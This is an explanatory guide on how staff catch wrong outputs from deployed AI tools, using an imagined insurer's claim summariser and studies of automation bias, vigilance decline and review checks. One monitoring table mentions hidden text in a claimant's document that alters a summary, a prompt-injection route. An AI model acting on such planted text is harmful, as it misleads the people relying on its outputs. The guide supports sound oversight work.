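# How staff can detect failures of the AI tools they operate

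## What counts as a failure, and who can see it

A deployed AI tool is software that an organisation uses in its ordinary work and whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of rules written by a programmer. These tools draft letters, summarise files, sort incoming requests, predict which borrowers will default, or carry out steps in other programs. When one fails, its output often has its usual form and no error message appears, so someone has to notice the failure from the content alone. The first people who can do so are often the employees who work with the outputs every day, few of whom helped build or test the tool.

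Many current AI tools run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing that continues a text piece by piece, choosing each piece from those its training makes likely. This choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers on different days.

The vendor builds the tool, sometimes around another company's model, and sells it. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Operating staff are the deployer's employees who use the outputs in their daily work, and validators assess whether the tool is fit for that work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hospital example. A radiologist works with a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans, and overrides it when it is wrong. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes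 in the tool's behaviour. One person can hold several of these roles.

A hypothetical insurer employs 20 claims handlers, who each receive 200 AI-written summaries of claim files a week, 4,000 in all. A handler reads each summary, opens the file if that seems necessary, and decides what to do about the claim. Two percent of the summaries contain a material error or omission, meaning one that could change what happens to the claim, such as a wrong date of loss or a missing policy exclusion. That makes 80 a week across the office, or about four for each handler. Nobody at the insurer knows these error figures at the outset.

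### Wrong outputs, error rates and silent failures

A wrong output is one that a competent person with all the facts would reject for the purpose at hand. For example, a summary that omits the claimant's occupation may be good enough for a claim for a broken window but wrong for a claim about lost earnings. The error rate is the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong, here 2%.

Engineers made much the same distinction long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, and a dependability failure as service failures that are more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable. A system can therefore fail occasionally and still be dependable. Whether four wrong summaries per handler per week is acceptable depends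 on the insurer's standard, which it may never have set.

A silent failure produces normal-looking outputs and no error message, whether it affects one summary or a tenth of them. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that deliver language models to users, explains how silent failures get past technical monitoring. The server returns a success code and passes every health check, even though the system has dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model. The "error rate" that technical dashboards often display usually measures failed requests, so a fluent summary with the wrong date of loss counts as a success.

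User complaints are a poor way to detect failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. Some users who gave no sign may still have noticed the failure, since the most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. The 79% is therefore better evidence of how little staff would learn by waiting for complaints than of how often the tool fooled people.

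The exact figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the labels. A second model agreed with it on 94% of cases, but both worked from the same short report of signals in each conversation, which probably raised their agreement. The conversations were also public chats, without an employer's files or procedures. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old requests to four recent models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that finding is weak because each test was a single exchange, so the user had no later turn to object.

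### Outages, misuse and bad purposes

An outage, in the everyday sense, is a period in which the tool delivers nothing or only an error message. Handlers notice it at once because the summaries stop. The terms can confuse readers of the engineering literature, because Avižienis and colleagues use "outage" to include any period of incorrect service and "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing at all. They call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

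Misuse of a sound tool is a separate problem. Suppose a handler asks the summariser whether the claimant is lying, and acts on the answer. The insurer bought the tool to condense files, and it may do that very well. If staff recorded this as a wrong summary, the vendor would look for a fault that does not exist, when the remedy is training or a restriction on what staff can ask.

A badly chosen purpose is harder to see from the outputs. The insurer might, for example, use a tool to rank claimants by how small a settlement each would accept. A competent person could agree that every ranking is accurate and still object strongly to producing it. Checking more outputs will not settle that objection, which should go to whoever approved the use.

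### Four hard cases

An AI tool's summary of an insurance claim gives the date of loss as 3 May. The handler opens the file, finds that the loss occurred on 3 March, before the policy began in April, and declines a claim that the insurer would otherwise have paid. The tool still failed, and the summary belongs in its error rate. Avižienis and colleagues describe how a component's failure can remain an error inside the larger system, as long as it does not affect the service that system delivers. Here, the larger system is the claims office, and the handler is part of its protection. If the insurer counts only mistakes that reach customers, it measures the tool's performance and the staff's vigilance together. It will then be unprepared if vigilance drops, for instance through automation bias. This is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

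The second case is a right answer from the wrong document. The summary correctly gives the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, as £250, but the tool took the figure from last year's policy and the amount happens not to have changed. If the summary cites last year's policy, the citation is wrong and a competent person would reject it. If it gives only the figure, the output contains nothing to reject and should not count towards the error rate. The tool's selection of documents is still faulty. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a latent error, one that is present but undetected, and it will produce a wrong output when a customer renews with a different excess. A check that only compares the figure with the current policy will always pass this summary, but a handler who happens to notice the error should report it.

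Suppose the insurer's written purpose for the tool is to summarise the evidence about the damage. A summary does this without error but leaves out an exclusion that rules out the claim. It meets the written purpose, but handlers use these summaries to decide claims, and for that use the output is wrong. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it departs from its specification (the statement, fixed in advance, of what is acceptable), or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They add that people may recognise the second kind of failure only afterwards, through its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Unlike the settlement-ranking tool, whose written purpose is the one the insurer really had, this tool was given the wrong written purpose, and the handlers may be the only people in a position to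 know it.

The last case is a tool that is accurate overall but often wrong for one group of customers. This is a failure, but the overall error rate doesn't show it. If 200 of the 4,000 weekly files contain translated documents, and the tool gets 40 of those summaries and 40 of the other 3,800 wrong, the overall error rate is still 2%. The rate is 20% for customers with translated documents and about 1% for everyone else. A single handler sees ten files with translated documents a week, about two of them with bad summaries, which gives the handler little reason to suspect a pattern.

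An AI tool can also produce worse summaries for one group of people without any single summary looking wrong. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 produced no significant differences between the male and female summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Someone reading only one of Gemma's summaries might have found nothing wrong with it, because the difference emerged from comparing many pairs. Rickman tested models released in 2024, outside live use, so the study is limited evidence about any particular tool now in service.

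### One case and many cases

A person can in principle detect a wrong output from a single case. For example, a handler can compare the AI tool's summary with the file, and a disagreement between them is enough to reveal a failure. Detecting a raised error rate requires looking across many cases.

Suppose the vendor updates the model and the insurer's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The average handler then receives eight wrong summaries a week instead of four. But if errors fall at random, a handler at the old rate would receive eight or more in about one week in twenty, so in an office of 20 this would happen to about one person every week. At the new rate, about one handler in ten still receives four or fewer in a given week. The weekly total for the whole office, however, rises from about 80 to about 160, and at the old rate it would seldom differ from 80 by more than 20. These figures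 assume that handlers recognise every wrong summary they receive, which is optimistic, and even then the doubling is obvious only to someone who adds up the reports of all 20.

Gaube and colleagues make the same division in their framework. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data collected over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. They write that some signals "emerge only at aggregate levels". In their framework, the people doing real-time oversight also report what they notice to those doing systemic oversight, since neither group has all the information.

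Aggregate figures can also miss failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures of measurement, describes a case from a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The system would have looked stable to anyone tracking only accuracy. A person who read its outputs all day might well have noticed that they had become monotonous, although the paper does not report whether anyone did.

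### Ground truth, validation and monitoring

Ground truth is the correct answer that people compare an output with to decide whether it is wrong. Sometimes there is no single correct answer, or nobody knows it. The correct date of loss is usually in the claim file. If a tool predicts that a borrower will default, the bank learns whether the prediction was right only months later, and it never learns this if it refuses the loan. A summary may have several acceptable versions, and experienced handlers will disagree about whether some omissions matter.

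Validation means assessing whether a tool is fit for its intended use, usually before it is used and after each important change. Monitoring means measuring the tool repeatedly while it is in use, to learn whether it still performs as expected. At the insurer, senior handlers might validate the tool by comparing 300 summaries with the underlying files before launch, then monitor it by repeating the comparison with fresh files every month. The validation result eventually goes out of date, partly because of drift, which is a change over time in the cases a tool receives or in how those cases relate to the right answers.

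*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the state of monitoring practice. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the right-hand column below applies to the invented insurer.

| Category | What people measure | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of summaries with a material error |
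| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours in which summaries arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | How often handlers open the file before deciding |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Hidden text in a claimant's document that alters the summary |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the handling of medical records meets privacy law |
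| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether some kinds of claimant come to receive less |

The categories came from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report a total attendance of over 250, although the numbers they list for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into themes. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The study carefully documents what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often deployed tools fail or how well any monitoring method works.

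Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still "nascent". They define monitoring loosely, as any type of measurement, and do not formally define validation. For functionality, the category closest to an error rate, the problems raised in the workshop and the literature were missing ground truth, the difficulty of detecting drift, and the lack of agreed baselines and of thresholds for action. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected the topic.

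Rao and colleagues also document that each party has only partial information. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer tells them, and deployers complain that they cannot see inside vendors' products. The insurer's vendor may hold technical logs from hundreds of customers without knowing the right answer for any claim. A handler can look up the right answer but sees only 200 of the 4,000 summaries. One workshop participant asked how to reduce the burden on end users of confirming that a model gives the expected results. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, along with who should do the monitoring.

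## How often people catch wrong outputs

When an employee reviews every output of an AI tool before acting on it, the review stops an error only if the employee looks closely enough to find it, recognises it as an error, and corrects it. An organisation that defends a tool by pointing to this review is assuming that all three happen.

Moderate failure rates at each step of this chain combine into a high overall failure rate. Suppose the insurer's handlers check 60% of the wrong summaries against the file, recognise the error in half of those, and correct 90% of the errors they recognise. They then stop 27% of the errors, or about 22 of the 80 the tool makes each week. These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the chain. Most of their experiments come from medicine, where it is fairly easy to show a qualified person a known error and record what happens. The results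 apply only roughly to a claims office.

### Looking at the output

Checking every output often conflicts with the reason for buying the tool. If it takes ten minutes to check a summary against its file, a claims handler with 200 summaries a week would need about 33 hours to check them all. The insurer bought the summariser to spare handlers that work.

People who do open the source may also look at it less carefully once the tool has given an answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). When the AI tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they fixated less often and for less time in those cases. A record that a handler opened the claim file is therefore weak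 evidence that the handler checked anything in it.

Many workers say they do not usually check AI answers. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* covers a survey of 2,000 UK workers, in which 24% said they verify an AI-generated answer before proceeding. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for O'Reilly, which sells training and responded to the results by recommending more of it. The figures are self-reported, and "verify" could mean anything from rereading the answer to finding the original document. In the same survey, 39% said they had acted on answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable, a figure that can include only the mistakes they later discovered.

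### Recognising the error

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to handle 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-generated draft reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one physician corrected all four.

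Some of the errors were fairly obvious. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one was a typo in the name of a medicine and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they found the drafts trustworthy.

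Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

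| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but still graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

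*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unmodified. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

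The physicians who received error-free advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three where both received error-free advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

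Neither experiment included people working without the tool, so automation bias may not explain all of these losses. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes this limitation of the mammography study, which can't show how often the same radiologists would have misgraded those 12 images unaided. In the Pakistani trial, the group with flawed advice also went without the three correct recommendations that helped the other group, so part of the gap may come from missing that help rather than from the errors.

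In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only 140. The doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the assistant's main suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where that suggestion was wrong and visible (57%), and in 19 of the 47 where it was wrong and hidden (40%).

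The doctors often made the same mistake as the tool without having seen its answer, probably because the cases were difficult for both. Seeing the wrong suggestion may have made these mistakes more common, by 17 points after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from 3 points fewer to 37 points more. The study is too small to confirm that effect, and one of its authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Still, it suggests that a raw count of how often people "follow" a wrong output will exaggerate the tool's influence on them. If an ambiguous claim file misleads both the summariser and the handler, for example, a deployer will not help much by telling handlers to trust the summariser less.

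*EduPanel* (2026) describes a tool that uses three language-model agents to rate teaching videos. In an experiment, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the tool's ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of false positives, where the tool reported something that was absent, but only 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was present.

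Evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers find omissions especially hard to catch. They might, since a reader has no incorrect sentence to react to. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

### Correcting it

People can edit an output without correcting its errors. Medical Economics reports that in the patient-message experiment, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least a fifth must therefore have edited a faulty draft and left the error in place, perhaps while improving the tone or shortening the text. A deployer that counts edited outputs as reviewed would have recorded these as successes.

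There is less evidence on what people do after they recognise an error. The experts in *EduPanel* rated the videos themselves and could revise their ratings after seeing the tool's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the tool's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a problem in an output without changing their own rating. But an expert whose original rating was sound had no reason to change it, so this is only weak evidence that people fail to act on the errors they notice.

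Staff can also catch an error without fully correcting it. For example, a claims handler who spots a wrong date of loss in an AI tool's summary may decide the claim from the file and leave the summary as it is. The customer gets the right decision, but a colleague who picks up the claim later reads the wrong date. If the handler tells nobody, the insurer also has no record that the tool made a mistake.

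### Automation bias, fading attention and rare errors

Automation bias affects both what people conclude and how hard they look. In the mammography experiment, radiologists who graded an image incorrectly after a wrong suggestion may have given the suggestion too much weight relative to what they could see. The radiologists whose gaze researchers tracked seem to have gathered less evidence to begin with. These problems need different remedies, because people can reconsider only the evidence they have looked at.

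*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement than when they saw it after. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when explanations written by a language model came first. In most workplaces, staff see the tool's output first, because the tool is meant to save them from starting with the source.

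Some deference is reasonable. If a summariser is right 98% of the time, a handler who accepts its summaries will nearly always be right, and will learn that checking rarely finds an error. But the habit of accepting them carries over to the wrong 2%, which look the same as the rest.

A second mechanism is the decline of attention over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948, in work prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and responded whenever it made a double jump, which it did rarely and at irregular intervals. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. Anyone paying attention could easily see the jumps, so the extra misses did not come from a lack of skill.

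In a passage that Medical Economics quotes, Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians' vigilance may also have dropped because most of the drafts contained no error. Their experiment could not isolate this effect, and reviewing 18 drafts is a short session compared with a day at work. Reading claims is also more varied than watching a dial, so a claims handler's attention may fade more slowly than that of Mackworth's volunteers, though it probably still fades to some extent.

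Separately, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners missed rare targets too.

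*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew in advance what proportion of each batch was cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the proportion rose, they missed a smaller share of the cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so they were becoming more willing to answer "cancerous".

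The insurer's numbers help explain this shift. A handler who performed like the experts in *EduPanel* would catch 44% of errors and object to 10% of correct outputs. Four of the handler's 200 weekly summaries are wrong, so the handler would catch about two of those and question about 20 correct ones. After a few weeks in which ten out of eleven suspicions were mistaken, most people would start to ignore small doubts, which saves time but means they miss more of the real errors.

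A second reader doesn't always reduce errors. Epping and colleagues combined the students' answers by taking the majority of seven randomly chosen judgements for each image. This reduced errors in most conditions, but when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority missed more of them than a typical individual did. The average student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, and all the students leaned the same way, so combining their votes made a miss more likely. Two claims handlers who both expect a summary to be free of errors will have a similar problem, although it helps if an objection from either one is enough to trigger a closer look.

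### Experiments and ordinary work

Experimenters plant many more errors than most staff would expect to see at work. The tool's output was wrong in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, compared with 2% at the imaginary insurer. A deployer might argue that it can learn little about its own staff from results obtained in such artificial conditions.

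The difference in rarity probably makes errors harder for the deployer to catch. If physicians miss two-thirds of the errors when more than one draft in five is faulty, the low-prevalence effect gives no reason to expect them to do better when only one in fifty is. Errors at work may not always be rare, though. Fox and colleagues report a companion audit that put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the three products wrote up telephone consultations as if they had included a physical examination. Each note contains many facts, but a doctor who signs ten such notes a day would still sign about three with an error.

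Other features of real work may help people catch errors. The physicians in the patient-message experiment did not know the patients, who were fictitious, and could not harm them. A doctor who saw the child yesterday may know that "stomach bug" is wrong, and a handler who spoke to the claimant last week may remember when the pipe burst. People may also take more care when someone could be hurt or when their own name is on the decision.

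The time available for each case could make people more or less likely to catch wrong outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case. The insurer's handlers, if they work a 40-hour week, have twelve minutes per claim, and in that time they must also make the decision and handle phone calls.

The most reassuring field evidence comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and the tool, so it does not show how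 often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions. A tool that makes few errors can improve the overall outcome even if people catch few of them.

Field studies of AI-drafted replies to patients are harder to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before anyone sent them. This suggests that clinicians at work do not send whatever the tool produces. But researchers commonly measured this editing by message length and how much of the text changed, and the physicians in the simulation showed that people can edit a draft without removing its error.

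Two other studies in Sánchez's review are more worrying. In one, the performance of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had deteriorated across the patient population without anyone noticing in routine use. An external validation gave it an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning it would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the other study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, but if AI assistance did erode the doctors' own skill, it also eroded their ability to notice the tool's mistakes.

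Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The judgment about size seems right, so a deployer should not use the two-thirds figure in its risk assessment as if it had been measured on its own staff. It also should not assume that staff will catch nearly everything, because qualified people missed a large share of the errors in every experiment above that planted them. Until a deployer has measured how often its own staff catch errors, it has no good basis for treating human review as a reliable safeguard.

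### Training, warnings and explanations

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was flawed. The training may have helped them somewhat, but this cannot be determined because the study had no untrained group for comparison. Long experience clearly helped the radiologists in the mammography study, but an employer cannot provide that through a course.

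Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As before, physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, but this time one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.

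Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a warning can help, although the true benefit could be quite small. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case signals together, so it did not measure the effect of each one separately.

The traffic lights were based on ratings from three other language models, which limits what the result implies for ordinary use. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, a language model's error may come from a confusing document or a common misconception in its training text. Other models may then make the same error and give the output a green light. Physicians who have learned to rely on the light might check that case less carefully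 than they would with no light at all.

Such warnings would also probably miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a language model to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each test compared a note containing one planted error with a clean copy. The models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. A traffic-light warning built this way would probably do little to help an insurer catch missing policy exclusions.

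The evidence on explanations is more complicated. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a single answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a single answer.

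When the model in Spitzer and colleagues' study was wrong, radiologists' answers matched its diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time with a single answer, and 63% to 80% of the time with a ranked list. Each format had between four and seven wrong diagnoses, and the wrong cases were not always the same across formats. These figures offer only limited support for the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors.

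Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single answer. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, they found no significant advantage for the reasoning. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured it. Step-by-step explanations seem to help people use a mostly accurate tool well, but it is much less clear whether they help people reject a wrong answer. The poor result for the ranked list shows that a longer output can lead to worse results.

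A Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article about the mammography study lists other measures that Dratsch has proposed: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. The study tested none of them. Showing probabilities would help only if they were accurate, and a handler who felt more accountable would still have only twelve minutes for a claim.

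The low-prevalence effect may be easier to counter. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The researchers mixed in other images with immediate feedback on the right answer, and varied how many of those were cancerous. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when a fifth were. An employer could try something similar by giving handlers regular practice on summaries with known errors and telling them straight away what they missed. This would make errors feel less rare without making the tool worse, and the employer could also use the planted errors to measure how many the handlers catch.

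## Checks that can expose a wrong output

Staff are more likely to catch a wrong output if they use an independent check, meaning one whose result would probably disagree with a wrong output. For example, they can check the total in an AI-written summary of a claim file by adding up the invoices in the file. The two figures will usually disagree if the summary's total is wrong.

Rereading an output to see whether it sounds right is usually not an independent check. The details a language model invents are usually plausible, so the text reads as smoothly as if they were true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Rereading can still expose a contradiction within the text or a claim the reader knows is false.

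Some invented figures show how much the choice of check matters at the insurer, where 2% of summaries are wrong. Suppose a handler rereads each summary and accepts 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 1.9% of the accepted summaries are still wrong, so rereading barely helps. If the handler instead compares each summary with the file, and accepts 95% of the correct ones but only 10% of the wrong ones, 0.2% of the accepted summaries are wrong.

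### One summary with two errors

Suppose the insurer receives a claim for water damage. The file contains a plumber's report, two repair invoices, the policy, and a note of a phone call with the claimant. An AI tool produces this summary:

> A pipe under the kitchen sink burst on 14 January. The plumber found that it had frozen. Repairs cost £3,150, made up of £1,900 for the floor and £1,250 for the cupboards. After the £250 excess, £2,900 is payable.

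The plumber's report gives no cause for the burst, so the tool invented the freezing. The tool also left out the phone call in which the claimant mentioned that the house had been empty since 28 November, a period of 47 days. The policy excludes water damage in homes unoccupied for more than 30 days. A handler who only rereads the summary will probably approve the payment, because a frozen pipe is plausible in January and the figures add up.

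A handler can trace each statement in the summary to the passage in the file that supports it. This exposes the invented cause as soon as the handler opens the plumber's report. Tracing takes a minute or two if the summary links each statement to a page, and longer if the handler has to search. It can't expose the missing phone call, because the summary has no statement about it. It also misses errors in the source, such as an invoice with the wrong amount.

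To find omissions, the handler has to read the file first, list the facts that could change the decision, and then look for each one in the summary. The phone call would be on that list. Reading the whole file takes about ten minutes, and the handler would still need to trace the summary's statements to be sure of finding the invented detail. A quicker version uses a short list of questions for each type of claim, such as whether anyone was living in the house. The handler must look for the answers in the file, not in the summary, and will miss any fact the questions don't cover.

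### Omissions in drafts to patients

A tool may also omit a question it should have asked. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth College study, compared language models' draft replies to patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared. The middle column covers small models without special preparation, and the right-hand column covers the same models after training on examples of better and worse replies.

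| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts before training | Drafts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Before training, the models seldom asked for information and very often offered an assessment or a plan. The percentages are estimates because the classifier that sorted the content made some mistakes, but the differences are too large for those mistakes to explain.

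Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Checking the draft's statements one at a time would not have led anyone to that question.

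### Recomputing, reconciling and answering first

A handler can recompute the figures in the water-damage summary in under a minute, and they are all correct. £1,900 plus £1,250 is £3,150, and subtracting the excess leaves £2,900. This check would have exposed an arithmetic error, but it misses the two errors the summary does contain and can't show whether the insurer owes the money at all. A handler who finds that every sum is right may trust the rest of the summary more than the check justifies.

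Reconciling means comparing the output with another record of the same facts. If the weather record for 14 January shows a low of 8°C, the handler has good reason to doubt the frozen pipe. Software can easily reconcile simple fields, such as the excess and the policy dates, for every summary. But the other record must come from a separate source. If the tool also filled in the claims database from the same documents, the database and the summary will probably contain the same mistakes. Reconciliation also requires someone to think of the right record. Electricity readings might show that the house was empty, but few handlers would ask for them unless they were already suspicious.

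Handlers can also read the file and note a provisional decision before they open the summary. This protects them from automation bias, and a careful reader would find the 30-day exclusion. However, it takes almost as much work as handling the claim without the tool, and it fails when an ambiguous file misleads both the handler and the tool. It may also miss the invented cause, since a handler who rightly declines the claim because the house was empty has no need to ask why the pipe burst.

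### Asking again, or asking another model

Running the same input again takes seconds, plus the time to compare the results. If the first summary gives freezing as the cause and the second gives corrosion, the handler knows that at least one is wrong. But the tool may well give freezing both times, because it is a common explanation for a pipe bursting in January. If the phone note is a scanned image that the tool cannot read, every run will omit it.

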